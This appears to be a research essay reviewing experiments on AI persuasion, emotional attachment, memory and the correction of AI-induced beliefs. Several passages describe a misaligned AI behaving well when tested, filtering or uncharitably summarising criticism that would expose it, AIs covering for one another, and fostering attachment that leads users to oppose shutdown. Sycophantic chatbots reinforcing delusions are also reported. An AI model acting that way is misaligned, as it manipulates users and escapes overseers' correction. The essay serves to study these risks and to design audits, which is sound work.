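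In a later essay, Linch puts AI's real-world persuasion between that of an ordinary person and a professional, and notes that industries that depend on persuasion have adopted AI no faster than other office work. Linch worries about what comes next, including long relationships, appeals to emotion and identity, and changes in what people think everyone else believes. None of these requires an irresistible argument. Past elections can't settle whether Linch is right about them. Tadepalli's search also covers them poorly, and it explicitly excludes an AI that controls a platform and manipulates its recommendations. The sceptics have the stronger case so far on chatbots that have to find an audience. Assistants and feeds already have an audience, and the evidence on them consists largely of one experiment with one cautious instruction.

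### Looking for a hidden slant

Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can look for it. They propose independent audits that send a chatbot the same prompts over time and check whether its replies become more political.

The study's data suggest that auditing could work well against a simple instruction. The assistant argued the assigned side to 44% of the stealth group and to fewer than 1% of the people whose assistant had no instruction. Basic income came up in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, so an auditor who held 100 similar conversations would have a 97% chance of seeing it at least once. One mention wouldn't prove that the assistant had an instruction, but an auditor would notice if a subject kept coming up far more often than it used to. A company that tried to push its users to the left or right in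 general would have to slant its replies on many topics, which would give auditors more to find.

A more selective persuader would be harder to catch. Auditors who use new accounts would learn little about an AI that tried to persuade only people it had known for a year, or did so only on the day before a vote. If a model had been slanted since it was first trained, auditors would have no unslanted earlier version to compare it with, though they could compare it with rival models. A misaligned AI might also recognise that it was being tested and behave well. Auditors could partly address these problems by studying real conversations that long-standing users agreed to share, but people may be least willing to share the conversations in which an assistant influences them most.

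## Do memory and attachment strengthen an AI's hold on a person?

An assistant that remembers a year of conversations with someone could use that history in two ways. It could fit its arguments to the person, for example by explaining a tax proposal in terms of the shop they run. It could also become something they would miss, so that they keep coming back whether or not they agree with it. People call both "personalised" AI, but tailoring the arguments would affect how far each conversation changes the person's mind, while attachment would affect whether they have another conversation at all.

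### Fitting the argument to the person

Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of personalising arguments in their 2025 experiments. In the simplest, the model was given the person's rating of a policy and the reasons they gave for it. In another, the researchers trained the model on conversations labelled with this information and nine further facts, such as age and party. In the third, a second model used all these facts to predict which of several replies would persuade that person most. Personalisation increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method increased it by more than 1 point. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence increased persuasion by 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive.

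A smaller experiment seemed to show a much larger benefit. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side for about ten minutes against either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents were told the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that people ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than when they debated a human who lacked them. When GPT-4 lacked the facts, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Human opponents were not measurably more persuasive when they had the same facts.

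The original paper also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the facts than without them, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) explain in an *Author Correction* that this was a calculation error. The estimated advantage is still large, at 49%, but the margin of error runs from −3% to +128%. Each version of GPT-4 debated only 150 people, too few to settle the question. The researchers also told GPT-4 to write only a sentence or two at each stage, whereas the models in the larger study could offer a dozen arguments. Choosing the right argument may matter more when there is room for just one.

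Other evidence for personalisation has weakened in a similar way. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, point out that every debunking conversation in the conspiracy-theory experiments was personalised, so those experiments can't show how much personalisation contributed. In the election study by Lin and colleagues, personalisation looked like the most effective strategy when the researchers analysed three experiments afterwards. But a fourth experiment, which included a group without personalisation, found no significant difference.

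Some psychologists think these experiments tailored their messages to the wrong facts about people. Someone who doesn't much care about being 43 or having a degree has no reason to respond to an argument aimed at 43-year-old graduates. Tailoring to personality and moral values may work better, and *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that messages fitted to these can outperform generic ones. An AI that had talked with someone for a year would know far more about their values than a six-question survey could show.

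Knowing more about a person doesn't make an AI more persuasive if it uses that knowledge clumsily. Yazan and colleagues had 407 British people read experts' advice that a fictional city should set money aside for the risks of its flood barrier project. Participants then talked with an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated. Everyone got the same arguments, but one version of the assistant announced that it would explain them through the person's job or hobby, another was warm, with praise and emojis, and a third did both. The plain assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Tailoring or warmth alone made it about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale, but combining them removed most of that loss.

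The analogies added about 21 words to each answer but no new information about the budget. They may also have made people suspect that the assistant was trying to win them over. An AI could use the same knowledge less obviously, by choosing which argument to make without saying why. But the best estimate for political persuasion is less than half a point, so better-tailored arguments are unlikely to be the main advantage of an AI that remembers its users.

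### Four weeks of daily conversation

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on attachment to AI. The researchers wanted to vary how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user while keeping everything else the same. Instructing it to be friendly would have been unreliable, because a user can ask it to stop.

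The researchers made Llama 3.1 70B warmer or colder by altering its internal calculations, which Meta lets anyone do. As a language model works out a reply, it represents the conversation as long lists of numbers. The researchers used about 16,000 examples, each pairing a warm reply with a cold one, to find a pattern of numbers associated with warmth, called a steering vector. Adding this vector partway through the calculations made the model joke, express feelings, claim experiences of its own and show interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model formal and distant. The researchers created five versions of the model: one unchanged, two with half or all of the vector added, and two with half or all of it subtracted.

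The researchers randomly gave each of 2,028 British adults one of the five versions. Participants talked with it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed personal subjects such as health and relationships, and half discussed British policy. Separately, half had an AI that received summaries of their earlier conversations, while the others started afresh each day. Another 1,506 people used the AI on only one day and answered a survey about a month later.

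The table compares the two friendlier versions with the two colder ones. Every difference except the one in helpfulness is statistically significant.

| Rated from 0 to 100 | Friendlier AI compared with colder AI |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
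| Reliance on the AI between conversations and for advice | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

In the first conversation, people found the friendlier versions of the AI 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. It narrowed because people had grown a little bored with the friendly AI and had come to find the cold one more engaging. They also felt less understood as the weeks passed, especially by the friendlier versions. Yet their sadness at the end of each week's conversations grew by about 2 points a week, and it grew faster with a friendlier AI. Kirk and colleagues compare this to habits such as gambling, in which people can keep wanting something even as they enjoy it less.

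That comparison may be too strong. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when the conversations were about to end for good, along with a study that paid £12 an hour and that 93% of participants said they had enjoyed. People are often sad when an evening class ends without being dependent on it. Everyone was paid and everyone faced the end of the study, so these factors can't explain why people with a friendlier AI were sadder, but they could explain much of the increase over time.

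About 23% of participants came to like the AI less while growing sadder to leave it. Some people would fit that pattern by chance, so comparing versions of the AI is more informative. About one more person fit the pattern for every 23 who had a friendlier AI instead of a colder one. About one more fit it for every 11 who discussed personal matters with a friendlier AI, compared with people who discussed policy with a colder one.

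The researchers also used people's behavior to measure attachment. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a last conversation to say goodbye, for no extra pay. Among those who had talked with the AI for a month, 44% accepted. The odds of accepting were about half as high among those who had used it once, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies.

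Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at moderate warmth, when the researchers added half the steering vector. At full strength, the AI's displays of emotion seem to have put people off. Kirk and colleagues also rated 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that they were becoming steadily more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model was about as warm as Llama with 0.28 of the vector added, which is more than halfway to the setting at which attachment peaked.

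In the year before the experiment, a third of participants had turned to AI for companionship or emotional support, mostly to general-purpose products such as ChatGPT. Only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. This gives some support to the premise that people will give AI their time, but daily use for this purpose was still rare in 2025.

The topic of conversation affected people's reliance on the AI more than the AI's manner did. Discussing personal matters instead of policy raised reliance by 8.6 points, about three times the effect of making the AI friendlier. The difference between personal and policy conversations grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. People could therefore find it harder to give up a serious assistant they consult about their marriage or health than a charming one they use for small talk.

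The experiment does not show how long attachment lasts, because the researchers did not survey the daily users again after contact ended. Among people who used the AI only once, those whose AI had been friendly were no more interested in AI companionship a month later than the others. A single session may have been too short to create any interest, or the interest may have faded by then.

### What memory adds

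Memory made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the AI, although they did notice it. People whose AI had a memory gave an average rating of 84 out of 100 when asked whether it seemed to remember their earlier conversations, compared with 33 for the rest. They also saw the AI as slightly more like a friend and less like a tool than the others did, by 3 points. Kirk and colleagues suggest that warmth can create an illusion of being known, since people without the memory feature still thought the friendlier versions remembered more.

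*Tailored to you*, an experiment by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), focused mainly on memory. For five days in a row, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking an AI for advice about their relationships. One group's AI received summaries of the previous days' conversations, another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire about the person's life and personality, and a third's started each day with no information about the person. People in all three groups felt closer to the AI each day and found it more competent and useful, and personalisation did not speed this up.

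Personalisation initially made people in both personalised groups less willing to take the AI's advice, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations after the first session. Memory can't have caused this, because the AI had nothing to remember on the first day. Both groups' AIs were instructed to personalise their replies, which may have made the AIs seem presumptuous. Willingness to take advice rose in every group over the week, and fastest among people whose AI had the questionnaire.

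Memory's clearest effect was on how much people revealed. The researchers counted statements about feelings, experiences, opinions and personal facts in each conversation. The number rose from day to day in every group, but about 60% faster when the AI remembered earlier conversations. These people did not describe their conversations as more intimate than the others did, so they may not have noticed that they were revealing more. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the difference in the average number of disclosures just missed statistical significance.

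If the result holds up, memory makes an AI better informed about a user without making it much more appealing. An AI that stays in contact would learn things that could help it persuade, such as which friend the user trusts about politics, what the user is ashamed of and which argument failed last month. Experiments that give a model a few facts before a single conversation don't test what it could do with such information.

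### The people who might disagree

An AI's influence would be much harder to undo if its users gradually stopped talking to people who might contradict it. Akbulut and colleagues found a possible early sign of this. After five days, people were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. Comfort with human advisers had fallen both in the group whose AI had a memory of earlier conversations and in the group whose AI had no information about them. In the group whose AI used a profile from a questionnaire, comfort with friends and experts held steady. The researchers suggest that an AI that recites a profile feels like a machine, while one that recalls yesterday's conversation can feel more like a person and take a person's place.

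That explanation doesn't easily fit the results, because participants whose AI had no information about them also became less comfortable with human advisers. The experiment also didn't include people who used no AI. Five days of thinking about difficult relationships might make anyone more reluctant to ask a friend for help.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. After one week and after two, Replika users wanted company and support more than the word-game players did, but this was no longer so after three.

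People who wanted company at the start tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their relationships, mostly for the better. These are correlations, and participants readily attributed humanlike qualities, with some even seeing them in the word games.

Only 155 people finished the trial, so it could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations. The much larger experiment by Kirk and colleagues also found no discernible effect of a friendlier AI on loneliness and social connection after four weeks. So far there is little sign that using an AI companion for a few weeks isolates people. Neither experiment can show what happens to someone who talks to a companion for several years, or who already had few friends.

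### Attachment and agreement

People can love their relatives, ask them for advice and be very sad to lose them, yet still reject their politics. A user could likewise be attached to an AI without adopting its views. The loyalty that matters for a takeover requires more than attachment, because the user would have to side with the AI on questions unrelated to their conversations.

Kirk and colleagues collected data that could help show whether attachment has this effect. The people assigned to discuss policy picked from 25 topics, the AI argued for the proposal, and participants rated their support before and after each conversation. Once a week, participants also discussed a moral dilemma and whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. But the researchers are keeping the persuasion results for a separate paper, so this one provides no evidence that the friendlier AI changed more minds,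 or that people who would miss it agreed with it more.

A null result in those data would not rule out an effect of attachment on persuasion, because the friendlier versions raised sadness at parting by only 6 points out of 100. Suppose an AI shifts the opinions of a completely attached person twice as much as those of someone with no attachment, and the shift grows evenly in between. If a conversation normally shifts opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, as the open conversation about basic income did, 6 more points of attachment would add only about 0.02. A simple comparison of two groups would need more than 60,000 people to detect that difference reliably.

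Other experiments suggest that liking an AI and believing it are separate things. In Yazan and colleagues' flood-barrier experiment, people who thought the assistant competent moved further towards its view, while those who felt emotionally comfortable relying on it moved less. The researchers measured both kinds of trust only after the conversation, so this doesn't show which caused which. *Sensed but Not Told* describes experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's emotional language and personality changed people's trust in it and their empathy, but didn't consistently change what they gave. In another donation experiment, *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), people with a favourable view of AI and chatbots did not give significantly more to the chatbot's charity than people with an unfavourable view.

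Research on human persuasion has the same gap. Salespeople have long believed that customers buy from people they like, but few experiments have directly tested whether liking someone makes people comply with them, according to the forum review *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots*.

Friendliness may even make it harder for an AI to convert people. As Kirk and colleagues made their model warmer, it also became more sycophantic, or more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. Its score on a standard test of sycophancy rose from 37% at the coldest setting they tried to 89% at the warmest. An AI like that would strengthen whatever its users already believed, including their objections to the cause it was promoting. To win them over, it would have to disagree with them at some point and risk the goodwill that brought them back. Sycophancy is less of a problem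 for an AI meant only to keep existing supporters.

Attachment may also carry over from one AI to another. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) followed people who already had AI companions while they used an unfamiliar, general-purpose chatbot for a month. Their feelings about their companion strongly predicted how they saw the chatbot, and the two grew more alike from the third week. If affection transfers this easily, people may be willing to replace an AI that has misled them with a safer one, but they could also feel goodwill toward a new AI before they have any reason to.

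Attachment to an AI could most directly increase people's support for it on questions about the AI itself. In the four-week experiment, people with a friendlier AI rated it 14 points more like a friend than people with a colder one did. They also leaned 5 points more towards believing that AI systems really are conscious and have feelings, although most participants still doubted it. Someone who thinks an AI can suffer has a reason to oppose switching it off, whether or not they agree with its views on other issues, such as tax.

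Part of this change in belief may be ordinary persuasion. The friendlier versions talked as though they had emotions and a life of their own, and after 20 conversations their users were somewhat more willing to believe it. Kirk and colleagues found no such change among people who had used the AI only once, and conclude that the change requires repeated contact. But they questioned the daily users immediately after their last conversation and the one-time users a month after their only one. A single conversation may instead have produced a smaller change that faded before anyone measured it.

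### How to test for loyalty

Researchers could test whether a relationship makes an AI more persuasive by giving people an assistant with a memory and a moderately warm manner for two months, and keeping it away from politics. Each person would then have one open conversation about a policy. The familiar assistant would make the case to a randomly chosen half. A new assistant, with the same model and instructions but a different name and no knowledge of the person, would make it to the rest. Any difference in how much the two groups' views changed would show what the relationship had added.

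Comparing a familiar assistant with an unfamiliar one is much more practical than comparing friendlier and colder versions, because it compares a whole relationship with none. If the unfamiliar assistant shifted opinions by 0.36 standard deviations and the familiar one by 0.54, a study would need about 970 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The eight-week experiment on stealth persuasion had more than three times as many participants, but it had no comparison group that received the same hidden arguments from an unfamiliar assistant.

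To test loyalty, researchers have to ask about more than the policy the assistant argued for. They could tell people which side the assistant favours on a new question, without giving its reasons, and see whether people move towards that side more than they would if a stranger favoured it. At least one question should concern the assistant's own future, such as whether to pass a law that would limit its memory or close the service.

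A loyalty experiment should also ask people to spend time or money, because opinions are a poor guide to action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the AI models and strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that got people to act. Providing information about an issue was among the best ways to change minds but the least effective way to get people to sign a petition. The experiment could ask people to sign a real petition or give up part of their payment to keep the assistant running.

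Finally, the researchers would take the assistant away from half the people at random, let the rest keep it with no further political argument, and survey everyone two months later. If those who lost it drifted back to their old views faster, then contact alone helps to preserve a change of mind. If both groups drifted back equally but the people who still had the assistant would pay to protect it, attachment would instead keep them using the AI, which could then persuade them again later.

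## Can doubts and corrections still get through?

Suppose an AI has persuaded someone of something false, and a friend makes a remark that conflicts with it. For the remark to change anything, the person has to notice the conflict and take it seriously. Then they have to check the claim somewhere other than the AI, or ask the AI and recognize what is wrong with its answer. If they look further, they need criticism that the AI hasn't already shortened or left out, and people to talk to who learned about the matter from other sources. An AI in daily contact can interfere at each of these steps.

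### The AI hears the doubt first

People may never come to doubt a chatbot that misleads them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued either for or against the theory, and in three of the four experiments it was allowed to invent evidence. In the first experiment, more than a quarter of its checkable claims in favour of the theories were false. Yet people who heard the case for a theory rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger and more informative than people who heard the case against one did, and their trust in AI rose more. Both groups rated the chatbot as about equally unbiased.

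When people disagree, each rebuttal they make brings to mind another reason to keep their view. But Tomaino found that they argue back less with an AI than with a human.

This habit could make a belief harder to correct after an AI has changed someone's mind. If a friend challenges the new belief, the person argues back because the friend is human, and thinks of new reasons to hold it while arguing. If they later take the friend's point to the AI, they listen to its reply. Nobody seems to have tested this sequence, but it follows from what Tomaino found, and it would mean that people resist the correction more than they resisted the persuasion.

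The essay about the politician and the adviser extends the worry to criticism from outside. Busy people already use AI to sort their reading. An AI that decides which reports and messages deserve attention can drop the ones that would expose it, or summarise them uncharitably. The essay's author accepts that some criticism will get past. Someone who lost a job because of the AI's lie might walk into the politician's office and demand a hearing. But the politician would set one angry visitor against a month of evidence from what look like separate sources, and would have good reasons to keep trusting the assistant. It has been right before, and politicians who distrust their own assistants will work more slowly. The author points to tobacco executives, who maintained for years that smoking was safe while others tried to correct them. (They also had a great deal of money at stake, and may not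 have believed what they said.)

A commenter on the essay doubted that developers would let their AIs "say what they want" about the biggest questions, such as whether AIs are misaligned or conscious. The author agreed that developers would try to prevent it, but wasn't sure they would succeed with a system that is hard to train. The commenter also asked what catastrophic thing an AI could convince people of that human advisers hadn't already. The author had no single example, but suggested that many decisions, each harmless enough alone, could add up to a catastrophe. That would also make correction harder, because journalists and opponents will organise to refute a large public falsehood, but hardly anyone will do so for a small private one about an adviser's loyalty.

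Filtering is also riskier for the AI than the essay suggests. The adviser can telephone the politician, or a reporter can ask about a letter that never appeared in the morning summary, and anyone can then compare the summary with the letter. A suppressed letter that comes to light is evidence against the AI, while a failed argument does it little harm. The essay avoids this problem partly by assuming that nobody has taken precautions and that different AIs would cover for one another.

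### Correction with the persuader absent

The best evidence that correction works comes from the same conspiracy experiments. Participants initially rated their belief in their theory between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale. The conversation typically lasted five or six minutes in the first two experiments. Afterwards, everyone who had heard the case for a theory read a notice that the AI might have used false information, and confirmed that they understood. They then talked with a second chatbot, which rebutted the false claims one by one, and rated their belief again.

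| Belief in the theory, in points out of 100 | GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | Standard GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Change after the AI argued for it | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| Change after the correction | −19.2 | −15.4 |
| Final belief compared with the start | −5.8 | −3.2 |

The correction more than undid the persuasion. One participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after the first conversation, then fell to 10 after the correction. The table's columns don't add up exactly because the researchers adjusted the first row for people's starting beliefs.

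In the fourth experiment, the second chatbot also reviewed the conversations in which the first had argued against a theory. The people in those conversations kept their new scepticism, so they were not simply agreeing with whichever chatbot they talked to last.

This correction had advantages that few real ones would have:

- The researchers told people plainly that they had probably heard false claims.
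- The second chatbot could read the whole earlier conversation, including the secret instructions to the first.
- It began within minutes, and participants had to go through it to finish the study.
- The first chatbot had gone.

The researchers did not measure belief again later, so nobody knows whether the correction lasted longer than the persuasion would have. They also didn't test the notice and the rebuttal separately. Most of the correction's effect might have come from learning that the source had been instructed to deceive, which is information that a friend who merely disagrees with an AI can't provide.

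The first chatbot's absence during the correction matters most here. No published experiment seems to have let an AI persuader reply to a correction. The nearest is *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), which added a second AI to the conversation as another listener. It reports that people tend to agree with the persuader when they see the second AI do so. That suggests what a persuader could do by speaking through several AIs, but neither AI was trying to correct the other.

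Other results allow a rough estimate of how much the AI's reply to a correction could achieve. Among the people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again months later, AI had originally moved opinions by 12.9 points and human persuaders by 7.3. Suppose a friend corrects someone about as well as those humans persuaded strangers, and that the effects simply add. The AI would move the person 12.9 points, the friend would bring them back to 5.6, and the AI's answer to the friend would add another 12.9, taking them to 18.5. The person would end up closer to the AI's position than if the friend had said nothing. But those conversations were about policies with respectable arguments on both sides. Someone exposing a lie has a stronger case to make, as the conspiracy experiments show.

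Researchers could test this fairly cheaply. After the correction, a randomly chosen half of the participants would go back to the first chatbot, show it the correction and ask for its response. The other half would talk with it about something else. Everyone would then rate their belief again and receive a final correction, which the first chatbot would have no chance to answer.

Persuasion would be harder to correct if the AI told the truth selectively. When Costello and colleagues instructed the model to use only accurate information, its arguments for conspiracy theories still raised belief by 4.6 points. In the first two experiments, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by about 11 points. Such conversations contain little that is false to refute, so a correction would have to supply what the AI left out, and the corrector would need to know the subject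 at least as well as the AI does.

Corrections can work even before the facts have settled. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes experiments run in the days after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. Conversations with an AI reduced belief in the new conspiracy theories, compared with a fact sheet or a chat about something else. One to two months later, these people were also less inclined to believe other conspiracy theories, but only in some of the analyses. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that such conversations corrected false beliefs but did not leave people with a lasting ability to tell true claims from false ones. People who keep hearing new claims from a persuader would therefore need repeated corrections.

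### An open door that few people used

An experiment in Beijing comes closer to the problem of correcting people's beliefs while a persuader is still active. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, recruited 1,800 university students and gave some of them 18 months of free access to tools for bypassing China's internet censorship. The researchers could see which foreign websites these students visited.

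Nearly half of the students never used the tools. Among those given only access, fewer than 5% used it to read foreign news, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary of the study.

Other students also got four months of encouragement. They received newsletters about foreign websites, then quizzes with small cash prizes for knowing what was in the foreign news. Their time on the Chinese-language site of the New York Times rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, nearly half of what the newspaper's American subscribers spend on its main site. The students kept reading after the prizes stopped, and when the free access ended, about 23% of those who had newly discovered foreign news paid to keep it. The encouraged students knew more about censored events, trusted the government less and were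 more pessimistic about the economy. On a ranking that combined all the outcomes, the median student moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th.

The Chinese government kept censoring the internet and running its own media throughout the experiment. Students changed their minds anyway, which is good evidence that people can revise their views while the persuader is still trying to influence them. However, state television could not ask a student what she had just read, or argue to her personally that it was misleading, as an AI could.

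Chen and Yang conclude that the students who did not look had underestimated what foreign news was worth to them, and would have kept doing so because they never tried it. Fear of punishment was probably not the reason, since a few newsletters and small prizes would hardly have changed frightened students' habits so lastingly. Yang told the American Economic Association that "we need to tell people where to look."

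Somebody who relies on one AI is in a similar position. A rival chatbot is free and takes a minute to open, but a person who feels well informed has no reason to open it. In Beijing, funded researchers used newsletters to encourage people to look at other sources. An AI that chooses someone's news and suggests what to read next has the same role as those newsletters, and it can leave out that encouragement without forbidding anything.

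### Conversations without an outsider

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism, tested whether chatbots raise doubts about a user's own ideas. It used scripted conversations about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. In *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026), Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan report on about 1,800 replies from ten chatbots. A "closed loop" is a long private exchange in which no one else interrupts.

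Arya, a chatbot from the company Gab.ai, produced most of the dangerous replies. Of its 180 replies, 162 were high-risk, compared with about one in 30 for the mainstream systems. Among these, companions did worse than general-purpose assistants because they more often offered sympathy without criticism. The mainstream systems' average risk rose from 1.6 to 2.1 on a five-point scale during a conversation, and their safeguards did not get noticeably stronger as the prompts became more extreme. Once a chatbot had adopted a way of responding, it usually kept it. Claude was the only model that consistently calmed conversations.

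The tests used scripts, so they measured what chatbots write, not how it affects readers. The rise from 1.6 to 2.1 is also modest. Arya's result is more telling for someone worried about deliberate persuasion. Results differed much more between chatbots than between prompts, which suggests that a company's choices about its model matter more than what the user writes.

Real conversations show milder versions of the same failure. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes exchanges in which an AI endorsed doubtful beliefs instead of testing them. In one, the AI called a paranoid suspicion "absolutely possible", listed the telltale signs and recommended unplugging immediately. In another, the user sometimes objected but generally accepted the AI's interpretation.

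In 2025 Allan Brooks, a recruiter near Toronto, spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking with ChatGPT about a mathematical theory. ChatGPT encouraged him to believe that the theory could break the encryption that protects the internet. Brooks did raise doubts, and New York Times reporters who studied the transcript found that he had asked for a reality check more than 50 times and that ChatGPT had reassured him every time. He finally described the theory to Google's chatbot Gemini, which he used for work. Gemini put the chance that it was real at close to zero, and he soon stopped believing in it.

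The reporters then gave parts of the original conversation to Gemini and Claude and had them continue it. Both went along with the theory much as ChatGPT had. Gemini seems to have helped Brooks because he started a new conversation with a short description and a direct question. A second opinion is much less useful if it builds on the first conversation.

One case can't show how often people escape a false belief, or how they do it. Reporters mostly hear from people who got out, or from the families of those who came to serious harm, so news coverage tends to miss people who quietly go on believing. Brooks's theory was also unusually easy to check because the mathematics either works or doesn't, whereas no chatbot can judge as clearly whether an adviser is loyal.

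### When friends ask the same source

Friends can correct what someone learned from a bad source, but only if they know something different. Suppose someone has five friends, each with an even chance of knowing that a claim is false. If the friends learned about the subject independently, the chance that none of them knows is 1 in 32. If all five rely on the same AI for the subject, either all of them know or none do, so the chance rises to 1 in 2, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

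An AI can mislead a group in this way even if it has no aims of its own. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) built a mathematical model in which many people try to estimate the same quantity. At each step, everyone gets a new, slightly inaccurate measurement. They communicate only with an AI, telling it what they think and how confident they are. The AI combines their answers with its own and reports the result, which each person adds to their own evidence.

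The error is that people treat the AI's answer as independent when part of it is their own opinion coming back. They count that opinion twice and become too confident. At the next step they report the excess confidence to the AI, which spreads it to everyone else. Whether this gets out of hand depends on

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

where *N* − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means taking the other's confidence at face value. Each round trip through the AI multiplies the borrowed confidence by this number. If it is below 1, the echoes die away, fresh measurements win and everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is above 1, confidence grows faster than evidence arrives, and the group settles on an answer shaped by whatever errors were common at the start. Later evidence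 is still accurate, but nobody gives it enough weight to matter.

With 100 people, the number passes 1 once each side gives the other's confidence a weight of slightly more than a tenth. This low threshold depends on the model's assumption that the AI adds up everyone's confidence as though each person were a separate witness. If the AI took an average instead, λ₁ would be 1/100 and the whole expression would equal λ₂, so people would have to trust the AI more than themselves before the group locked in. Qiu and colleagues also point out that people give each voice less weight as a group grows, and that fact-checking and an AI's independent knowledge work against lock-in.

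They followed the model with a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played an authority that could see everyone's opinion. After 200 rounds on each of four topics, opinions had bunched near one end of the scale. But the simulated people had instructions about how far to trust the authority, and they had no outside influences such as a job, a spouse or a newspaper.

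The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed about 840,000 ChatGPT conversations, held over a year by about 167,000 people, and measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were. If users and the model influence each other, variety should fall, and fall faster after each update trained on newer human data. For ideas about morality, politics and religion, variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward after all three updates they could examine. When they followed the most active individual users, all six measures showed less variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. Variety in what people type is also an indirect measure of what they believe. The researchers call the evidence preliminary, which seems right.

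People may also keep an AI's more dubious ideas to themselves. In the last of the conspiracy experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 raised private belief in the theories by more than 20 points when told to argue for them. The share of people willing to post in support of their theory rose by only about 9 percentage points, a change that could be due to chance. Arguments against the theories had a much greater effect on what people were willing to post. Keeping quiet slows the spread of a false belief among friends, but it also means they may never find out that there is something to correct.

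Even true and interesting news doesn't spread far. In Beijing, a student whose roommate read foreign news and knew about a censored event was only 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it too. Chen and Yang calculated that giving many more students free access to foreign news would still leave most students uninformed, but that also encouraging every student to read it would inform nearly all of them.

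### A second AI

If people tend to believe an AI, another AI may be the best corrector. It can read a long conversation in seconds and patiently answer every claim in it. In the second conspiracy experiment, standard GPT-4o argued for the theories and a separate copy of the same model reversed the effect, so the corrector did not have to be a better model.

That works when the fault lies in the instructions, for example when a government or company has told an honest model to deceive. A fresh copy without those instructions will tell the truth. If the model itself is misaligned, its copies probably share its aims, so the corrector has to be a different model. Models can respond differently to the same instructions. When Costello and colleagues told four leading models to promote conspiracy theories, three did so, but the fourth, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theories, and its users'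 belief in them fell by 14 points.

The essay about the politician offers only limited reassurance that rival AIs would help. Different AIs might cooperate even if they had different goals, and an honest one might not have access to what a dishonest one was telling people. If two AIs did argue in front of a politician, the politician might ignore the dispute or switch from one persuader to another. The essay describes debate, a line of safety research in which AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, as somewhat promising, but says busy people probably wouldn't use it.

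A persuader could also discredit its rivals in advance. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic belief that most economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some people read a short message claiming that ChatGPT was biased against their party, with a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive beside a politician from the other side. The message made the correction 28% less effective. Among people who didn't read it, 34% abandoned their belief completely, compared with 22% of those who did. Those who read it also argued more and were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again.

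An AI in daily contact could deliver that message whenever a rival came up, and fit it to the user's politics. Still, the correction kept 72% of its effect. The same tactic also works against an AI, since anyone who wanted to weaken its influence could claim, truthfully or not, that its owner was on a particular side.

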